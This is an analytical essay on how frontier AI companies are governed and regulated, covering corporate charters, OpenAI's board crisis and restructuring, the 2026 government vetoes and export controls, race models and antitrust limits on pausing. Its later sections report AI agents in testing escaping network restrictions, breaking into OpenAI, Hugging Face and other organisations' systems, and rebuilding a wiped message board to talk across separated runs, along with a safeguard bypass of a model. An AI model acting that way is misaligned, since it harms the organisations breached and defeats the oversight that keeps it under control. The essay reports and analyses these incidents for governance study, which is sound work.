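Two options in the statute would make the mission easier to enforce. PBCs only have to report to their shareholders on the public benefit every two years, but a charter can require them to report more often, publish the reports and have an outside body certify them. A charter can also treat directors' failure to balance profit with the public benefit as bad faith, which would remove their usual protection against damages. Few people would want to be directors on those terms, because there is no common measure for profit and the good of humanity. Stricter reporting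 would be much easier to introduce.

People outside the company have little recourse in other legal systems either. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several common-law countries and concerns companies that adopt AI. It finds that employees have very little ability to enforce directors' duties, even though some of those countries' statutes recognise employees' interests.

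| Who decides | What they must serve | Who can sue them over it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of an ordinary corporation | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Directors of a PBC | A balance of three interests | Shareholders with 2%, or with $2 million of stock if that is less and the company is listed |
| Directors of a charity | Its charitable purpose | Typically other directors and the state's attorney general |
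| Anthropic's trustees | The trust's purpose | The company and some large, long-standing shareholders, according to its lawyers |

### Two boards, and gates between stages

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Carter (2026) argues that voluntary structures, including Anthropic's, cannot withstand the pressures of AI development. He proposes that Delaware create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, with separate boards for management and technical oversight. The law would define each board's authority and require AI systems to pass "development gates".

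He adapts this from Germany, where a public company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss the managers. Nobody may sit on both. In the largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board.

A gate is a point at which work stops until someone with authority approves the next stage. An AI company could have one before its staff start using a new model and another before customers do. Under an ordinary board, managers go ahead unless the directors intervene, so directors who know too little let everything through. With a gate, managers can't go ahead until the technical board is satisfied, so they have a reason to keep it informed.

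Germany's two-board system has not always prevented serious misconduct. Volkswagen had two boards when it cheated on diesel emissions tests, and so did Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. A technical board would have expertise that those supervisory boards may have lacked, but its independence would depend heavily on who appoints it. If Mark Zuckerberg's votes elected Meta's technical directors, they could delay a model he wanted only until he replaced them.

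A company that disliked Delaware's new rules might also leave. SpaceX and Tesla both moved their legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Delaware earns a great deal from incorporation fees, so it has a reason to keep its largest companies.

### Committees and auditors

A smaller reform would be to create a board committee responsible for the risks of the company's models. Large American banks must already have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member experienced in managing risk at a big, complex firm. The bank's chief risk officer reports to both this committee and the chief executive, so directors can hear a warning even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. An AI company's committee could receive safety test results in the same way. Directors who then ignored a warning of illegal conduct would be more exposed to liability under *Caremark*.

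A committee can be ineffective. Silicon Valley Bank had one, yet the bank went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer and failed in March 2023.

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They are employees, but in a well-designed system the board's audit committee approves their budget and the appointment or dismissal of their head, so that managers can't easily punish them for reporting bad news. In an AI company they could check that staff really ran the safety tests described to the board, and that the model in use is the one the testers examined. They could also look for models that executives had kept for themselves, the form of tunnelling that ordinary accounts would not reveal. This would require people who understand how the models are trained, whom AI companies compete fiercely to hire. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to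 have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely told investors it was complying might face a claim for misleading them, but this would punish the false statement, not the missing safeguard.

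External audits of company accounts became more reliable when governments changed who hires auditors and who checks their work. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason not to upset Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave audit committees the power to hire and pay outside auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell, and created a public body to inspect them. AI auditors have no comparable inspector and lack the settled standards that accountants use. Without these, the auditor under the accord could do anything from investigating rigorously to certifying whatever the company has written down.

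### November 2023

OpenAI has already tested a board that shareholders could not remove. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, capping investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors and had no duty to maximise profit.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last. One of the directors who voted to dismiss him later said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, assured them all of jobs. Within a week Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

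*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) uses this episode to revise a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a company with scruples gradually loses them because a bidder can offer to buy it and run it more profitably without them. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the harm and sells. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore drop the scruples before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Their remedies, such as special share classes and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations, take power from shareholders.

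The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies have used these remedies against the wrong people. The companies' staff and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also own large stakes, and unlike ordinary shareholders they can cripple a company by leaving. An engineer on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, but if she also owns shares that might make her rich, she may favour a riskier and more profitable course.

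OpenAI's staff had seldom been able to sell their shares. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. While Altman was out as chief executive, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering whether to value their stakes at zero. Microsoft's influence came largely from the computers it provided to OpenAI. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

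The chapter's account of motives is explicitly speculative. The directors gave staff very little explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Many employees may have followed Altman because they trusted him more than a board they hardly knew. If so, directors who had prepared a successor and a convincing explanation might have prevailed, and the episode is less informative about boards in general. I think it is strong evidence that formal authority is not enough, but weaker evidence that money was the reason the board lost.

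A stock market listing would change these pressures without removing them. Staff who can sell their shares on an exchange don't depend on any one private sale, so a boardroom crisis threatens them less directly. But they would see every day in the share price what the board's caution was costing. Lenders can be just as powerful when a company needs cash, as MPower's shareholders discovered, and an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could be in a similar position.

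The chapter considers giving staff more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has not. Someone would have to measure safety, however, and a board that was itself drifting would be a poor choice. Some dangers might also appear long after the three years.

The company could also borrow money on terms that reward the mission, and use it to pay people in cash instead of shares. With one kind of bond, the company would not have to repay the lender if it met its social goals. With another, cheap debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Private start-ups probably could not find enough willing lenders, according to the chapter. A listed company could offer such bonds to the general public, which fits Bostrom's hope for a broad base of investors, but it would probably raise only a small part of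 what AI development costs.

### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI next planned to free its business from the non-profit's control. Former employees, academics and others objected in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control of a new PBC. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who had signed the letter, still objected that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, which a PBC would not have by default. The new plan also dropped the limit on investors' profits.

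The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that met part of this complaint. The main ones were:

- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order precautions, including a halt to the release of a model.
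- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These terms are stricter than the PBC statute, which has directors balance three interests and so lets them defend almost any choice. Directors who may consider only the mission cannot cite profit as a reason to release an unsafe model. The foundation also remains a charity, so a public official can hold its directors to its purpose without owning shares.

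The overlap between the two boards weakens this arrangement. At the time of the conversion, all but two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation's 26 per cent stake also gives it a large financial interest in the company's success. If the committee halted an important release, it might face opposition from the same staff and partners as the board did in 2023.

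AGI Corp could copy most of these terms in its charter, but it could not easily reproduce the leverage that the attorneys general had over OpenAI because it started as a charity. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that corporate law already regulates AI, citing Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which relied on charitable purpose and directors' duties. Musk would have had much weaker grounds under that law if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company.

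### Whether better design helps

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) is more hopeful than the Harvard chapter. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think PBC status alone achieves little, but they point to companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, for example, which makes insulin and Ozempic. Most studies find that such companies perform about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Evidence about their social effects is scarcer but also fairly favourable. So a board that answers to no shareholder can run a successful business for a long time.

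The Danish companies are an imperfect guide, because few of them need as much outside capital as AI companies do, or employ people whom a rival could quickly hire away. According to the Harvard chapter, foundation ownership seems to work best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do while they serve one-year terms.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that the government strengthen these structures. Companies with better governance could get lighter regulation or preference for public contracts, which would offset some of the advantage of less careful competitors. Regulators could also appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority, to gain information and some voice. These directors would own no shares, and a chief executive would find them hard to replace. Bostrom mentions something similar for periods of very rapid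 progress, when officials might work inside the company or an oversight board might monitor it continuously. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether unusual structures make AI companies safer, and they warn that regulators might relax too soon because a company's governance looks impressive. Since only inspection could show whether a board is effective, it would be strange to reward a company for its board by inspecting it less.

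Another option is a federal charter, which Frazier favours. Every leading AI developer would need a licence from the national government to exist as a company, much as national banks do, and the government could require particular boards, committees and audits. A company could not avoid these requirements by moving from Delaware to Texas, and oversight would no longer depend on two state attorneys general with limited resources. The regulator could revoke the charter of a company that behaved dangerously, but it could also threaten to do so when a company had merely displeased the president, and foreign shareholders would have to trust it not to.

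## Regulation by the host government

Under OGI, the host government could set safety standards, block releases, halt development and vet technical staff. These powers would be nearly as strong as the power to grant or revoke an AI developer's charter, which no American agency yet has. The United States already vets staff at defence companies through security clearances. Bostrom calls government rules the other half of the governance picture, alongside ownership. He does not work them out, but he relies on them in one of his main safety arguments, that a dangerous system would have to get past both the company and the government.

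### What a second veto adds

Suppose a company and the government would each stop half of the dangerous systems the company builds. If their mistakes are unrelated, the government catches half of what the company misses, so a quarter of the dangerous systems get through. But a government that sees only the company's evidence will tend to make the same mistakes as the company. In the worst case, it misses every system the company missed, and half get through, as they would without a government veto.

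Most real cases would fall in between. With these numbers, the proportion that gets through is 0.25 + 0.25r, where r is the correlation between the two sets of mistakes (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if identical). If r were 0.6, 40 per cent would get through.

Vetoes also stop good systems. If the company and the government each wrongly block 10 per cent of these, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

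| | Dangerous systems that get through | Good systems lost |
|---|---|---|
| One veto | 50% | 10% |
| Two vetoes, unrelated mistakes | 25% | 19% |
| Two vetoes, identical mistakes | 50% | 10% |

Whether the extra veto is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they could do. If 50 out of every 1,000 new systems are dangerous, a second, unrelated veto stops 12 or 13 more of them and blocks about 86 more good ones. Blocking roughly seven good systems to stop each dangerous one is worthwhile if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a minor security flaw. Many of the blocks would also be temporary.

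When a company and the government can each veto a system, each may rely too much on the other. A company that expects the government to catch its errors may test less, and officials may go easy on a company with a good reputation. If each stopped only 30 per cent of dangerous systems, 49 per cent would get through (0.7 × 0.7), almost the same as with one careful judge.

Bostrom says a government-run project would have only one veto. A government could appoint an independent regulator for its own project, but it may not want one if the work is secret. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave civilian reactors an independent regulator but left the weapons laboratories outside that regulator's authority. So Bostrom's claim is plausible for a military AGI project, the kind he mostly has in mind.

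### The government's veto in June 2026

The US government held back leading AI models twice in June 2026, and neither time did it use a law written for AI.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which sets up a voluntary review of new models. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The White House abruptly postponed signing that draft (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the final order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences,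 permits or advance clearance. The order therefore gives the government no veto over a company's decision to release a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped a release in another way, with an export-control order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who work on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came on 12 June and required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

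Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially halt all new releases. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company for being unwilling to address the problem.

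The government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so customers were still worse off after the controls ended. If Anthropic's account is right, the government wrongly blocked a good system. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it says that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

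OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had no legal duty to wait under the June order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI first released the model to around 20 organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed (Quartz, 2026). The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

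Export control is a strange way to regulate safety. The Commerce Department's letter lifting the order, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says that Anthropic no longer needs a licence for exports, including "deemed" exports, in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. While the order was in force, an American criminal could therefore have gone on using Fable legally, but a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. The order was also a crude way to vet staff, because it considered only their nationality.

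Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It wanted officials to use this power through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence, but the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern. At the end of the month, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

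### What the companies stopped

The companies used their own veto several times in the following months, mainly on training and testing. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

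Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest example so far of the company's veto, one of Bostrom's two, since OpenAI gave up a valuable product without a public order from the government.

Most of the other pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) judges a company's control by whether it can name the person who may stop a system and show that someone has used or tested that power. OpenAI has now shown that it can stop. It would be useful to know who decided, and whether someone with more interest in the October release could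 have overruled that person. How long a company can pause while its rivals carry on depends on how many rivals it has, as the next section discusses.

### Harm before release

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a United Nations panel's findings on the incident. The agents used a message board to communicate between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. After OpenAI wiped the board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

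Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into the live systems of real organisations.

A veto over release could not have prevented any of this, because the agents did the damage while their developers were still testing them. Even the 90 days of access in the May draft might have begun too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. By then a company has chosen how to train the model, what to let it connect to, and which incidents to treat as minor.

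Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that rules on AI products apply mainly when a company releases them, although its own staff often use the most capable versions first. A company that wanted to seize power with its AI would not need to sell it. Bostrom suggests that the host government could guard against such a company by monitoring it closely, which would require far more access than reviewing finished products.

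Drug regulation offers a partial solution. An American drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to prove that a test environment is secure before running powerful agents in it. The regulator could not approve every test, since a developer may run thousands in a day. It would instead have to approve the environment and the procedures, then inspect them without warning. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs already work under a similar system.

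In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that governments should regulate the company instead of the individual model, partly because developers change their models almost weekly. Regulating the company could cover research practices, security and internal use as well as products. It would also let officials see nearly everything the company does, which shareholders worried about seizure may not welcome.

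### The laws in force

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over AI models, though it hosts none of the leading American developers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

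Even if the Commission keeps a model out of Europe, it cannot stop an American company from training or using it in the United States. Mehta notes that the Act largely does not cover tools a company builds only for its own use.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating advanced AI, but Congress has not. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the law covers at least part of what the AI Act leaves out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

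The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure, and neither state requires a developer to get approval before a release. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in as revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws might still matter through the courts, because directors can monitor compliance with a published framework and shareholders can sue over it. However, the laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

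By early October 2026 Congress had not given any agency a general power to block an AI model for being unsafe. Mehta points out that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents. The White House's September accord is voluntary. Anthropic's experience shows that the US government, the host in Bostrom's main example, can veto a model in practice, but it has to use laws written for other purposes.

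### Does the model simply let companies do as they like?

A LessWrong reader complained that OGI's philosophy seemed to be to let companies do as they like and let events unfold. Bostrom replied that this was not quite right. Under OGI, the government regulates companies, or perhaps partners with them, instead of running its own project or handing the work to an international body. When another reader suggested banning profitable activities that harm the public and offering prizes for useful ones, Bostrom said both would be fully consistent with the model.

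The reply answers the complaint as the reader put it, since someone who wants very strict regulation can accept OGI, but so can someone who wants almost none. Bostrom does not specify the minimum that the government's framework for responsible AI must contain. The voluntary review of June 2026 is a government-defined framework. If it is enough, a host government can satisfy this part of OGI without being able to stop anything. If it is not, the United States is further from the model than Bostrom suggests when he calls OGI basically the status quo.

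The two-vetoes argument would be easier to assess if Bostrom set a minimum standard for host-government regulation. The standard might include a legal power to halt training as well as release, access to evidence that the company has not selected, and a right of appeal for the company. He could add this without changing his claims about ownership.

### Rules that take longer than the technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models later, and the Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal. Even a recent law can fail to cover the models it was meant to regulate. Several governments defined those models by how much computing power was used to train them. Ball notes that many of these thresholds would have missed the new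 "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but got much of their ability from extra training at a later stage.

Bostrom expects this problem to become much worse if AI improves very quickly. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations, and concludes that competent people will need discretion to decide as events unfold. The outcome would then depend heavily on who those people were.

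The events of June complicate his picture a little. The Commerce Department acted quickly, three days after Anthropic's release. It had discretion but no agreed way to judge how serious the problem was. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A regulator that wrote such a scale in advance could act within days and still explain its decision.

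Some rules could operate automatically. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by an amount fixed beforehand, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Mehta wants stronger safeguards to apply to AI developers automatically as their models become more capable. One of his measures multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and the other for how many people and systems it can affect.

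The measure is simple to calculate but can understate the risk from an isolated model. A model with a compute score of 100 that can act almost independently (0.9) but runs in a sealed test environment (0.01) scores only 0.9. If it escapes and its reach increases to 0.5, its score rises to 45, but safeguards based on that score would come late. Mehta therefore sets a minimum for reach, so that a powerful model never counts as harmless just because its developer has isolated it. With an illustrative minimum of 0.2, the same model would score 18 before it escaped. Choosing the minimum would still require the kind of judgement the formula was meant to replace.

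### Officials and evaluators inside the company

Regulators who must use discretion to make fast decisions need to know what is happening inside the company. Bostrom suggests embedding officials in the company, setting up an oversight board, and holding regular meetings between the company and a government task force. The US Defense Department already posts staff at its contractors' plants to check quality and compliance.

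The AI companies have offered a private version. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These evaluators might have understood the strange network traffic in May sooner than OpenAI's engineers did. They would also make the government less likely to make the same mistakes as the company, provided they could report to the government without the company's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that outside evaluators today can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. The evaluators would therefore provide better evidence for deciding whether to use a veto, but would not have a veto themselves.

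Officials who work inside a company may come to see things its way. The Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Moving officials between companies every year or two would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how a company trains its models. An oversight board outside the company could be more independent, but it would depend on others for information about the company.

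A public-private partnership would go furthest. The state would help run the company, perhaps to the point of soft nationalisation, in which the state has extensive control but the company remains privately owned. Bostrom thinks the two vetoes might provide even more checks in versions like this. That seems doubtful, because officials who help set a release date, and whose careers depend on the project's success, are poorly placed to judge whether the system is safe. The two vetoes become less independent as the government moves from inspecting the company to managing it.

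### Private certifiers

Ball would avoid a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. Under his proposal, the government would authorise and oversee as many private bodies as it sees fit, and these bodies would certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but if a developer joined and met a higher standard of care than the law normally expects, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, so a method that worked badly could disappear without an act of Congress. Mehta mentions a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which companies would buy oversight from competing regulators that the government licenses.

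Competition between certifiers could also reward leniency. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best grade. Frontier AI would be worse in one respect, because certifiers would have so few customers. If five developers each supplied a fifth of a certifier's income, losing one would hurt it badly. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, the most important of which is government oversight. But officials would need enough expertise to tell a good certifier from a bad one, which is much of the expertise they would need to regulate the developers directly.

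The reward, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, also addresses some dangers better than others. It is valuable to a company that sells a model criminals might exploit, but it gives developers little extra reason to secure internal tests, because nobody outside the company is using the model then. A careless developer could also stay out of the scheme and accept the risk of being sued.

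A reader of Bostrom's proposal suggested nearly the opposite approach, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "foom liability", named after a slang word for a sudden, huge increase in AI's abilities. Developers would pay heavily for near misses, and since they might owe more than they own, the law could make them buy insurance. Insurers would then risk their own money when they judged whether a company was careful, but they would have to set premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

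### Who influences the regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because a few companies have a large stake in the rules while each member of the public has only a small one. AI companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology, which gives them a further advantage.

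OGI would make regulatory capture more likely in one important way, by giving powerful people a financial stake in the company being regulated. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves from excessive government control by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts, and he suggests that AI companies might do something similar. The powerful shareholders he counts on to resist seizure would add to this pressure, because a senator with a large holding in AGI Corp would have a financial reason to oppose an expensive safety order. The government would have the same incentive if it owned shares. With 5 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion, it would lose $10 billion if an order to stop training reduced the share price by a tenth.

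An obvious precaution would be to bar regulators from owning shares in the companies they oversee. Politicians outside the agency could still invest, and they would control its budget, so the ban would protect individual regulatory decisions better than it would protect the agency's funding.

Officials can also be too hostile to a company. Before the June order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department. But when an agency can shut down a product without publishing its reasons, people can't tell whether such a dispute played a part, which is another argument for the statutory process that Anthropic asked for.

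*Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and US officials prompted the order. Amazon sells its own AI models, so it might gain from a competitor's trouble, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and business partners. Whatever its motives, Amazon gave the government evidence that Anthropic had not selected. Anthropic defended itself by running the same test on models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. If only one company were developing advanced AI, the government could not hear from a rival's researchers or compare the company's model with a rival's.

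## One company or several

The benefits of having several AI companies include evidence from competitors and lower prices. Bostrom reasons that if AGI is basically one more general-purpose technology, competing companies should deliver faster progress and better value than a monopolist. Customers, including those who own no shares, get some of the profit a single company would have kept. Investors who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in all of them.

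The same competition weakens the company's veto, because if one company withholds a profitable but dangerous product, another can sell it. Bostrom therefore sees an argument for OGI-1, or at least for very few companies, if the leading developer may need to pause to work on safety. But a company with a long lead would have great power over customers and governments, with no competitor to limit it.

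The number of companies affects the risk of accidents too. If each of five developers independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), so fewer developers would be safer. But having several companies limits the damage from a fault in any one company's product. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while computers that used its competitors' software kept working.

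### What a lead is worth

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

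In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety and still win, and halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 leaves 60 per cent.

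The lead tends to be smaller with more teams. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from a range, the average gap between first and second is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Shared ownership could reduce enmity between companies, since owners who also hold shares in a rival lose less when that rival wins. Some ownership already overlaps. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an AI Central newsletter article, notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and that Amazon and Alphabet have large gains from AI investments. However, companies with the same owners may also compete less on price. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping ownership had raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 per cent, though other economists dispute this. If OGI-N's investors all diversify as Bostrom suggests, OGI-N may lose some of the competition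 that made it attractive.

The model leaves out what the winner does with its power, and it assumes the leader wants to use its lead to improve safety. AGI Corp's controllers might prefer to use it to make more profit or get further ahead.

### Pausing together

Several companies could pause without losing ground if they all paused at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, so only a penalty would stop it. But if the companies fear a disaster enough, each might be willing to stop provided the others did, and reliable verification could suffice.

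American antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination between AI companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a standard example. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei asked in September for a waiver so that AI companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that such limits could count as restricting output or slowing innovation. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

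Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe is lawful and increases output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by asking to slow down, when they could have proposed shared safety procedures that would slow releases as a consequence. Agreements about safety can also do harm. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

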